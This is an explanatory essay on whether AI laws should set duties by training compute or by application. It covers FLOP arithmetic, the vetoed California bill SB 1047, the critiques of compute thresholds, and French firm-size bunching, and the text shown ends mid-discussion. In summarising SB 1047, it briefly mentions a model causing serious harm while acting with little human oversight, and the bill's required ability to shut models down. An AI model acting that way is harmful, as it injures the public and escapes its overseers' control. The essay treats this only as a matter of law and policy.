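# Regulating AI by model size or by application: do size thresholds push developers and users toward smaller models?

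## What size-based and application-based rules are

A law on artificial intelligence has to define which systems and companies it covers, and it can do so by the size of the model (the trained program at the core of an AI product) or by how the model is used. Under a size-based rule, a company takes on duties when it trains a model with more than a set amount of computation, regardless of how people later use it. Under an application-based rule, an employer that uses software to rank job applicants, or a bank that uses it to score borrowers, takes on duties toward those people, whatever the model's size.

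The choice between size-based and application-based rules matters partly because companies respond to it. Critics of size-based rules argue that they reward developers (the companies that train models or substantially modify them) for staying just under the threshold. Deployers (the companies and public bodies that use AI in their own activities) would then also have a reason to choose models below the threshold, where, the critics say, risks go unchecked. The argument depends on what "size" means, because the word covers two quantities that do not always increase together.

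### Measuring the size of a model

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters, plus instructions for combining them. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the model as tokens, each a word or part of a word, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction slightly.

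Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article by Pistillo and colleagues, compares this total to the distance a car has traveled, as opposed to its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its top speed. At that rate, 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips a week, and real training runs take longer because they reach only a fraction of top speed.

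For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Heim, explain the factor of 6 in a study for the European Commission's research service, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count.

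Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (16.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

That is the line in the European Union's AI Act. Now double the parameters and use about five times as much text, 83 trillion tokens:

6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (83 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

That is the line in California's SB 53. The second model has twice the parameters of the first and ten times the training compute.

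The formula is approximate but accurate enough to be useful. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6 percent. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a margin of error of 30 percent, so a developer could in good faith report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model whose true total was a little over 10²⁵. When thresholds are a factor of ten apart, this matters little except to a developer whose model is close to one of them.

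Two of the Commission's unnamed examples in the same guidelines show that a model can be smaller in parameters but larger in training compute. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The other has only 0.6 billion parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice as much. Only the second model exceeds 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission uses as a rough marker of which models legally count as general-purpose.

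Compute thresholds use the second meaning of size, applying a legal duty above a set amount of training compute. Deployers usually care about the first, parameter count, because it largely determines what a model costs to run. A company that saves money by switching to a model with half the parameters may still be using a covered model, one within the scope of the rule. A developer can also get under a threshold by cutting the training data without reducing the parameters. But the amount of data laboratories train on limits how small a covered model can be. A model with 10 billion parameters would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, well beyond the "dozens of trillions" that Erben and colleagues describe laboratories using.

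Fine-tuning is one of two techniques that complicate the count. It means training an existing model further for a narrower purpose, such as answering a bank's customers. Heim and Koessler estimate that it usually takes around 1 percent of the compute used in the main training run, but improvements made after that run, including fine-tuning, can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

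Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one to give it some of the larger model's abilities. Under the Commission's guidelines, the smaller model's developer does not have to count the compute used to train the larger one.

### Where a law can attach

Suppose a supermarket chain uses a language model to help choose its checkout staff. A legislature could impose a duty at five points in the process leading to that use.

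A law can impose duties at several stages, from training a model to using it. The earliest is the training run, which the developer might have to report to a regulator before it starts. At release, when the developer offers the model to customers or posts its parameters for anyone to download, it might have to publish test results. A software firm might then build the model into a recruitment product by adding a user interface, a database and standing instructions. This product is the deployed system, and the law might require the firm to test it for bias before selling it. The last stage is use. A supermarket chain that runs 4,000 job applications through the product might have to tell the applicants and let them ask for a human decision. A law can also apply to the company as a whole. Such an entity-based rule might require any developer with revenue or research spending above a set figure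 to keep a written safety plan, whichever models it trains.

Which companies a law covers is a separate question from what it requires of them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats designing regulation as a matter of matching entities to obligations, with thresholds as the standard tool. A compute threshold determines only who has to comply, and the obligation can apply much later, such as when a developer has to report a serious incident months after release.

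The case for attaching duties early rests on the idea that a few decisions create most of the danger. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that risks such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or help with biological weapons could stem largely from a handful of decisions by the developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. These decisions include whether to start a large training run and whether to release the resulting model. Unfair hiring is different, because nobody knows when the training run starts that a supermarket will later use the model to sort job applicants.

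*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty on inference, the computation a model performs each time it answers a request. Pistillo and colleagues had already noted in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that developers can get an equally capable system with less training compute by shifting spending to inference.

### Why legislators chose compute

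Training compute is an attractive basis for size thresholds mostly for practical reasons. Developers can estimate it before training begins, because they have to plan and pay for the run anyway. The calculation takes almost no effort compared with testing what a finished model can do. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and more capable models can do more damage if misused.

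Models trained with more compute also cost more to train. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million at 10²⁶, excluding staff and earlier experiments. A high enough threshold therefore exempts startups and university groups without having to define them. This protection weakens if the threshold stays fixed, because by the figures they cite, the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years.

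They also compared compute with other measures a law could use. These are some of their ratings:

| Measure | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to circumvent | Known before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Tests of capability | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
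| Applications | High for some risks, low for others | Medium | Medium | Sometimes |

The ratings are a first pass by two researchers who favor compute thresholds, and they are not based on measurement. Still, they show why a legislator might reject the more obvious criteria. Parameter counts are easy to manipulate because a developer can prune parameters from a finished model without necessarily making it less capable. Applications track some risks better than compute does, but a general-purpose model has no particular application when its developer starts training it.

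Compute gets only "medium" for tracking risk. Heim and Koessler call it a "very crude proxy", so they conclude that a compute threshold should work as an initial filter. It should identify the models that deserve a closer look, bring them to the regulator's attention, and make their developers spend money on finding out what the models can do. Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous tasks, should then largely determine which safeguards the developer needs. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses contaminated sites, where a contaminant concentration above a set level leads to a fuller study.

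President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was the main American example of a size-based rule before President Trump revoked it. It required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, though no developer had officially reported training one at the time.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion piece, defends the same two-stage design as a protection for small companies. Without some threshold, a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities would have to require expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that foreseeably pose no such danger. The largest companies could afford those tests, but many startups could not. This argument seems right, but it supports having a filter more than it supports basing the filter on compute.

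None of these authors proposed compute thresholds as a replacement for rules on use. Heim and Koessler write that most requirements in a full framework for AI should not depend on training compute. They think discrimination in hiring, education and public services calls for rules at the point of application, and that copyright and privacy rules should bind every general-purpose model regardless of size. The choice between regulating size and regulating use is much starker in political debate than in their paper, which makes the most careful case for compute thresholds.

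Two of the claimed advantages look weaker now than they did in 2024. One is verification. Heim and Koessler pointed out that companies renting out chips could confirm how much computing a developer had used without seeing its secrets. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU and US regimes, among others, have relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Outsiders may therefore not be able to trust the figures, even though compute is easy to calculate.

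The other is resistance to circumvention, and the original argument for it bears directly on the critics' complaint. With a given design and training method, less compute produces a less capable model. A developer that stayed below the threshold would therefore have a model that was less capable and less dangerous to the public. If that always held, a move to smaller models would be nearly harmless.

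The link between training compute and risk holds only while training methods stay the same. Heim and Koessler knew that methods improve, but expected the link to weaken gradually. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes a more abrupt change. OpenAI's o1 far outperformed the company's earlier GPT-4o on hard science and mathematics questions after a small amount of extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI argues that spending the same compute on additional ordinary training would barely have changed performance. The technique needs a strong model to start from, but it means that some training operations can now improve a model far more than others, a difference that total compute doesn't reflect.

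By 2025, Heim had conceded part of the point in a paper with Erben and other colleagues. They wrote that compute thresholds "inherently create selective pressure" toward methods that use less compute, and worried that this might discourage promising research that needs a lot of it. The critics, by contrast, are concerned about what developers build instead and whether anyone checks it.

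## California's vetoed bill SB 1047 and the argument stated in full

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, a size-based rule that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophes. Its duties were much heavier than the reporting requirement in President Biden's executive order. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, and one of his main objections was that it sorted models by size. Many of the best-known statements of the case against compute thresholds come from the debate over this bill.

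### What the bill covered

According to the archived text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered a model only if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer estimated this cost itself, and the estimate had to be reasonable.

The cost test was added later; the original bill counted only operations, according to AI policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Ball points out that a cost test raises the compute threshold over time, because $100 million buys more computing each year. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every two years, $100 million would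 buy nearly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP two years later. This is only a rough guide, because cloud prices differ from their estimate of chip costs.

Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. A law firm that spent $200,000 adapting a covered model to legal documents would not have taken on a developer's duties. Its model would have been a "derivative", and the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care that it posed no unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Derivatives were essentially copies of a covered model, modified or not. Distillation trains a separate, small model on a covered model's outputs without copying the model itself, so it would probably have been a way to avoid these rules.

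From 2027, a state agency would have revised the compute figures every year, taking into account how much computing had gone into models that seemed likely to cause serious harm. According to *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the agency could not have revised the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation. It therefore had no way to cover a dangerous model that was cheap to train. Once 10²⁶ operations cost less than $100 million, lowering the compute figure would not have covered any more models, because a model trained with fewer operations would also have cost less than $100 million.

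### What developers would have had to do

The bill required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The developer also had to publish the protocol, with redactions where necessary. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; or comparable harm by a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

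The bill also set duties that continued after release. It required developers to have an outside auditor check their compliance every year from 2026, to send the attorney general an annual statement signed by a senior officer, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It required companies renting out very large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model. A business that only used a covered model would have had none of these duties.

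The bill also tied maximum penalties to the cost of compute. For a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum was $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one, apart from any damages. Among developers whose models were above the threshold, those that spent less on computing therefore faced a lower maximum penalty.

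The drafters anticipated some kinds of avoidance. A court could hold affiliated companies jointly responsible if they had structured themselves to escape liability unreasonably. The bill had no comparable provision for a company that simply trained a smaller model. It did, however, forbid developers of covered models to stop their staff from warning the attorney general about another dangerous model, even one the bill didn't cover.

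Among prominent AI researchers, Fortune (2024) listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as supporters of the bill, and Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng as critics. Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which the bill would likely have covered, also opposed it. They and several trade associations argued that it would hamper innovation by regulating how companies develop models instead of the harms that people cause by using them (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

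### Newsom's objection

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted. He objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", he warned, so a law focused on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He gave no example of such a smaller model.

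In his veto message, the governor also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This description is loose, because the bill put its duties on the model's developer. A shop that used a covered model to answer questions about opening hours would have had no paperwork to do.

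Newsom's claim that SB 1047 missed dangerous small models is more modest than the argument that size-based rules push people toward them. He could be right even if every developer trained the same models and every customer bought the same products as they would have without the bill. The incentive argument would be wrong in that case, because it requires people to change their behavior in response to the threshold.

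This difference matters to a legislature because if a size-based rule merely misses some models, those models are no worse regulated than before, and the legislature can add a second rule to cover them. But if the rule moves development or use to unchecked models, it can undo some of its own protection and, in a bad case, leave the public less safe than with no law. In Newsom's message, the "false sense of security" is the closest thing to an effect on behavior, but it concerns the public's vigilance. The message never suggests that a developer would train a smaller model to escape the bill.

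### The incentive argument in numbered premises

There are two versions of the stronger argument, one about developers and one about their customers. The developer version goes like this:

1. A law imposes duties on models above a compute threshold, and lighter duties or none on models below it.
2. A developer can tell in advance which side of the threshold a planned model will fall on, and can change the plan.
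3. For some developers, complying would cost more than they would lose by training a model just below the threshold.
4. Those developers train below the threshold.
5. Models just below the threshold can still cause the harms that the law aims to prevent.
6. No other rule or practice checks those models as well.

So the law moves some development toward models that are about as risky and less closely checked.

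The user version starts from the same law but takes a different route:

1. A law imposes duties on models above a compute threshold, and lighter duties or none on models below it.
2. Because of those duties, covered models become more expensive, arrive later, or come with more restrictions on what customers can do or where they can do it.
3. For some customers, a model below the threshold is a close enough substitute for this to change their choice.
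4. Those customers switch to the smaller model, and not to another covered model or to no AI at all.
5. The smaller model does at least as much harm in their hands as the covered one would have done.
6. No other rule or practice checks those models as well.

So the law moves some use toward models that are as risky or riskier, and less closely checked.

In the developer version of the argument, a developer who trains below the threshold never creates the larger model, which avoids any danger that model would have posed. Anyone making this argument therefore has to show that the smaller model is nearly as dangerous. In the user version, the covered model still exists and other people still use it, so there is no such reduction in danger.

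The user version has a different problem, because switching to a smaller model matters only if it affects the harm the law targets. A retailer that switches to a weaker model for customer service may annoy more customers, but that doesn't affect the risk of biological weapons. For a bill like SB 1047, the relevant users are malicious ones. A criminal whom a covered model refuses to help may turn to an uncovered model without safeguards, and price has little to do with that choice. The argument then depends on whether the smaller model is capable enough to help. Ordinary users matter more for laws aimed at everyday harms such as unfair hiring, where a less accurate model could make more mistakes about applicants.

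Neither version of the argument is enough to show that the law should regulate use instead of model size. That conclusion also requires that rules on use would catch the same harms in time without creating equally bad incentives.

### Who makes the developer version

Dean Ball made the argument explicitly in spring 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Ball compares compute thresholds with the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates American banks differently depending on how much capital they hold. Such rules also distort incentives, but companies generally want to grow, whereas compute is a cost they want to cut even without a law. A compute threshold is therefore "yet another incentive to find ways to use less compute".

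Developers' existing incentive to cut costs also makes the law's own effect harder to detect. A developer that can get the same model with a tenth less computing on a $100 million run saves $10 million whether or not a threshold exists. If models become more efficient after a threshold takes effect, most of the change may be unrelated to the threshold. A company that learns to train more efficiently can also keep spending the same amount and get a better model, and Ball acknowledges that frontier developers aim for massive scale.

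Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, makes the same argument in its policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). It writes that developers may adopt techniques that improve performance without more computing "in order to remain below thresholds". One form of gaming it describes is "throttling the amount of training compute where possible" and making up the difference with other methods. The primer states the developer version of the argument clearly, but as a prediction, and it names no developer that has done this.

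The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has made the argument in several places. It invests in AI startups, so it has a direct interest in which companies a law covers. In *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, an a16z conversation recorded after California passed SB 53, the firm's head of AI policy, Matt Perault, calls thresholds "almost made to be gamed" and imagines companies holding off on training to avoid one. Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner, expects that "the gaming will come from the large companies", which could have a firm abroad do part of the training and then take back the open model, or distill a large model into a smaller one.

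This is in tension with a16z's main complaint. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that compute and cost thresholds will cover startups by mistake, because a small team can raise and spend enormous sums on training. A startup that cannot avoid the threshold is not being pushed below it. Both complaints could still be true of different companies, with large developers staying below the threshold while small ones exceed it, but each complaint would need its own evidence.

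They also worry that a cost threshold could include spending on research and failed experiments, which by their estimate make up as much as 90 percent of the true cost of developing a model. SB 1047 would not have done this, because its $100 million test counted only the cost of the computing used to train the model.

### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, wrote the essay that Cohere's primer draws on. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) concludes that the thresholds in force at the time were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The essay is the most developed technical criticism of compute thresholds from this period, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still treated the problem Hooker describes as unresolved in 2026.

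Hooker first argues that performance depends less on compute than it used to. Better data, distillation, longer inputs and access to tools can all improve a model with little or no extra training compute. Hooker cites a public leaderboard of open models, where the best daily score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59 percent to 77.15 percent over about two years. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, scored lower than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion.

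These comparisons support the argument less than they seem to. They rank models by parameters, while the laws count training compute. Hooker also notes that no deployed model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP and that the EU's lower threshold would affect only a handful. So the leaderboard mostly compares models that were all below the thresholds. It shows that developers were getting much more out of small models, and that a fixed threshold would eventually stop covering abilities it once covered. It doesn't show that a model just below the threshold can match the best model above it at the same moment, which a developer deciding whether to move below the threshold would want to know.

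Hooker next argues that a legislature can place a threshold well only if it knows at what scale dangerous abilities appear. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word in a text, but what the model can do with that skill is harder to forecast. Hooker points out that many scaling studies rest on fewer than 100 data points, since each point requires training an expensive model. Some skills improve predictably, as code generation has across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but others are erratic. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo and colleagues favor such thresholds but allow for "occasional surprising leaps." Hooker objects that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number.

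Hooker's remarks on gaming are mostly about which compute counts toward the total. Hooker thinks the 2024 rules left "many loopholes that are easy to exploit" because they did not settle this. For models that consist of many specialized parts and use only a few on each input, it was unclear whether the compute for every part should count. Some products combine several separately trained models. Developers also often start from a model that another developer trained, and nobody has a full record of the compute behind it.

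The clearest example comes from President Biden's executive order, which set a much lower reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A developer could keep biological data just under half of the training material and face only the general threshold of 10²⁶, which is a thousand times higher. Hooker names Galactica-120B as a model that could already work with biological sequences without being trained mainly on them. The lower threshold also covered models it perhaps should not have, such as the biological model xTrimoPGLM, which exceeded it sixfold without obviously being riskier than earlier models.

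A developer that changes its data mix or leaves some computing out of the count escapes the rule without making its model smaller. This avoidance is a good reason to define the count more carefully, as the European Commission has since tried to do in its guidelines, but it is different from a move toward small models. Hooker does say that risky small models will escape audits as they improve. Newsom makes the same point, but Hooker supports it with better evidence.

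Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that moves. Fixed limits work well for stable measures such as birth weight or blood alcohol, but governments often use relative limits for things that change quickly. The EU, for example, counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60 percent of the median, so the threshold moves with incomes. For AI, Hooker suggests auditing the models that rank in the top 5 to 10 percent each year on an index that combines compute with tests of performance and risk.

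### Nobody quite makes the user version

None of Newsom, Hooker, Cohere, Ball or a16z sets out every step from duties on covered models to customers switching to smaller ones. Appenzeller comes closest. He reports that some startups have decided against expanding to Europe because the rules there are too complicated. Some open models also have licenses that exclude people in the European Union, so a European startup loses access to what may be an important component. This supports the premise that regulation can make models harder to get, but Appenzeller doesn't say that these startups turn to smaller models or that the replacements are more dangerous.

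He also describes American companies slowing their open releases because they fear liability, while some of the best open models now come from China. A customer could respond by switching from an American model to a Chinese one of the same size. That would be a problem of jurisdiction and might have little to do with a compute threshold.

Price alone is a weak reason to expect customers to switch models. A hypothetical developer that earns $2 billion a year from a covered model and passes on $5 million in compliance costs in full would raise its prices by 0.25%. A customer paying $400,000 a year would pay an extra $1,000, while rebuilding a product around another model would usually cost far more. Delays, refusals and withdrawal from a market are more likely to make customers leave.

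### "Regulate applications rather than technology"

The best-known alternative to SB 1047 was to regulate how AI is used. Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain, argued in an op-ed for TIME that "legislators should regulate applications rather than technology". An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and the company that makes the motor can't control which. In a statement to the US Senate, he compared AI with electricity, which also has too many uses to list easily.

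Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, traces the position to earlier American law, which placed no special duties on the protocols that carry web pages and email but held people responsible for how they used them. Similarly, the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but has no separate rules for making hammers. Laws against fraud, discrimination and unfair business practices already apply when someone uses AI to break them, so Perault would spend money on training prosecutors before writing new rules for developers. In a later podcast, a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, Perault and two colleagues described rules on development as "hard to define, easy to loophole".

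Most of this case doesn't depend on anyone choosing a smaller model to stay below a threshold. Ng's argument is about who controls the harm, and Perault's is largely about competition and the reach of existing law. Both arguments could hold even if no developer has ever shrunk a model to avoid regulation. Someone who accepts the whole incentive argument could also respond by revising the threshold.

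The analogies work best where the harm is limited and can be remedied afterward. If a bank's software turns down borrowers because of their race, a regulator can order the bank to stop and to compensate them. SB 1047 was aimed at preventing mass casualties, which punishing the attacker cannot undo. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, argued in a reply to the veto that a rule on use would leave the government telling people what they may do with a dangerous system, "with no way to enforce that on users". He thinks it far better to make sure that developers build such systems safely.

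Ng's list shows where the two sides disagree. Governments control the manufacture of bombs but not of motors, because most of a bomb's danger comes from its other parts. If a frontier model adds little to what a criminal could do anyway, it resembles the motor, and rules on use make sense. It is closer to the explosive if it supplies expertise the criminal lacks. The abilities of the most capable models therefore matter more here than the history of internet protocols.

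Even a16z no longer argues only for regulating how AI is used. Its nine-point agenda for federal legislation puts punishing harmful uses first, but a16z also wants a national standard for model transparency and protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks. A transparency standard would place a duty on developers, although a much lighter one than SB 1047 would have imposed.

### When moving below the line would pay

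The developer version turns on a comparison that is easy to write down. A developer moves below the line if

cost of complying > earnings from the preferred model − earnings from the best model below the line

All the figures in the following example are invented, and "earnings" means what is left after every cost except compliance.

| | Larger firm | Smaller firm |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings from the preferred model, above the line | $1,000 million | $100 million |
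| Earnings from a model just below the line | $970 million | $98 million |
| Loss from moving | $30 million | $2 million |
| Choice if complying costs $1 million | Stays above | Stays above |
| Choice if complying costs $5 million | Stays above | Moves below |
| Choice if complying costs $40 million | Moves below | Moves below |

The larger firm would lose 3 percent of its earnings by moving to the less capable model and the smaller firm 2 percent, so their proportional losses are about equal. But an audit or a safety protocol may cost both firms a similar amount, and $5 million is half a percent of the larger firm's earnings and 5 percent of the smaller firm's.

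Even a law with a $100 million cost test, such as SB 1047, could cover a small firm that has not yet hired a lawyer. Appenzeller describes AI companies of about seven people, most with doctorates in computer science, that spend much of their investors' money on computing. He says some startups spent $100 million on training within their first year.

The example could describe many companies or almost none, depending on the actual cost of compliance. Among the critics, Appenzeller and Perault warn of "steep compliance costs" but give no dollar figure, and Newsom and Ball don't give one either. The penalties in SB 1047 don't indicate that cost, because a developer would pay them only for breaking the law. Without an estimate, nobody can say whether the cost would have been closer to the smaller firm's $2 million or the larger firm's $30 million.

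Also, only the costs the law adds are relevant to a developer's decision. Ball notes that the largest companies already test their models extensively for dangerous behavior. If a developer would have spent $20 million on testing anyway and the law raises that to $23 million, only the extra $3 million counts. A startup that had planned no testing would pay the full amount, which again makes smaller developers more likely to move.

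Delay could matter more than the money spent on compliance. Suppose both invented firms sell a model for two years before a successor replaces it, and safety checks delay its release by one month without delaying the successor. The larger firm would lose about $42 million and the smaller about $4 million, enough to push both below the line. SB 1047 set no waiting period, so any delay would have depended on how much time its required testing added to what the developer already did. Appenzeller describes competition between startups as a foot race, which suggests that founders would worry about lost time at least as much as about the cost of audits.

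### How defenders of thresholds reply

Supporters of SB 1047 see the exemption of smaller models as its purpose. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* opens its summary by saying that a developer spending less than $100 million on training computing, or less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model, had essentially nothing to worry about unless it rented out very large computing clusters. On this view, the bill would be working as intended if a company trained a smaller model to avoid it, because the company would then be less dangerous.

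The reply is sound if a model with less compute is safer. It does little to address a developer that cuts compute by a tenth and recovers the lost ability through distillation or better data, which is the case that worries Cohere and Hooker. As Transformer recalls, some earlier versions of the bill also covered models with capabilities similar to those of a model above the compute line, so a developer could not have escaped the bill by matching a covered model's performance with less compute. This made coverage uncertain, because a developer would have had to judge before training whether its model would turn out to be similar enough. Transformer calls the clause "a bit of a fudge", though sometimes a necessary one. The final bill had no such clause, which made it more predictable but also easier to avoid.

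Transformer argues that testing every new model would burden startups more than thresholds do. This is an objection to dropping thresholds and testing everything, but it applies less well to Hooker's proposal to audit only the top 5 to 10 percent of models. Ranking models still requires some information about all of them, however, so small developers would probably be asked for scores on standard tests even under Hooker's proposal. Heim and Koessler would use both compute thresholds and capability thresholds, and regard the contest between them as misguided.

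The strongest objection to the developer version of the argument is that frontier companies have too much to gain from scale. A developer planning a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to cut its training compute by 90% to stay at 10²⁶, and might lose its place among the leaders. Transformer noted in 2024 that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, and that the top companies were committing further to that strategy. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, with the number growing faster each year. That forecast is consistent with the objection, though it does not test how companies respond to regulation.

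But as more of the industry reaches a fixed threshold, more developers will also be just below it. Ball saw a dilemma for governments. If they raise the threshold to keep up with the frontier, smaller developers will soon reach today's dangerous capabilities without any duties, and if they don't, it will eventually cover much of the industry. SB 1047's dollar test would have raised the threshold more or less automatically.

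The companies most likely to respond to a threshold are therefore those just reaching it. A developer planning a model of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP could drop below 10²⁶ by cutting its compute by less than a tenth, and would probably lose little. If many developers did this, an unusual number of models would cluster just below the threshold. Economists call this bunching and have found it at size thresholds in other fields.

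## What size thresholds did to French firms, Japanese cars and Nvidia chips

To detect bunching, economists count firms or products by whatever the law measures, such as staff or weight, and estimate how many there would have been at each size without the threshold. The estimate is usually a smooth curve fitted to sizes that the threshold does not affect. If the actual count rises well above the curve on the side of the threshold with lighter rules, firms have probably changed their size or their products to avoid the stricter ones.

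The count alone can't distinguish a firm that stopped hiring at 49 employees from one that has 53 but reports 49. Similarly, a regulator reading developers' reports could not tell whether a developer used less compute to train a model or left some out of its report. Only actual reductions in compute would support the claim that thresholds push developers toward smaller models.

### French firms with 49 employees

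In France, many labor laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. In the years economists have studied most, a firm that reached this size had to set up a works council (a committee of elected staff representatives) with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, create a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and send the labor ministry details of every employment contract each month. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these duties from tax returns for 1995 to 2007. The returns cover about 2.2 million firms a year, and the main estimates use the roughly 200,000 in manufacturing.

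Larger firms are rarer than smaller ones, and the decline usually follows a regular pattern. For French manufacturing, the estimate is

number of firms with n employees ≈ constant × n^(−1.8)

On this pattern, there should be about 4 percent fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49. But in 2018, 1,213 French firms declared 49 employees on their tax returns and only 537 declared 50, which is 56 percent fewer. The counts are from *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025), a study by the government policy institute France Stratégie.

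Garicano and colleagues found a surplus of firms with just under 50 workers and a shortage of firms with 50 to about 59. Above that range, the number of firms falls with size at the normal rate again, but from a lower level. They attribute the surplus and shortage to firms staying below the threshold, and the lower level to larger firms employing fewer people than they would without the duties. In their model, this pattern implies that the duties cost as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor. Hiring a 50th worker adds a cost of about a fifth of one worker's annual wage, or roughly €6,700, and the cost rises with each further hire.

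The estimated total loss, 3.4 percent of GDP, is far more than firms stopping at 49 workers could cause alone. Much of it comes from assuming that French wages cannot fall enough to offset the cost of the duties, so people lose their jobs. If wages could fall freely, the loss would be 1.3 percent of GDP, nearly all of it the cost of carrying out the duties. Only 0.02 percent of GDP would be lost because people work in the wrong firms. The 3.4 percent is therefore mainly an estimate of what the duties cost in a rigid labor market, and it is weak evidence of harm from bunching.

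Garicano and colleagues doubted that firms were lying about how many people they employed. Employers who lied risked heavy fines and even prison, and in 2009 France had 2,190 inspectors, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues checked the tax returns against payroll records in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (2022). Employers must file these records for each worker's social security and are fined for errors. When the researchers used the payroll records to recalculate each firm's headcount under the tax return's definition, the spike at 49 disappeared.

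The share of firms declaring fewer employees than their payroll records show also rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent at the threshold, where under-reporting benefits them. Careless counting would not explain why firms with 50 employees became more likely to leave out one and firms with 51 to leave out two, just enough to report 49.

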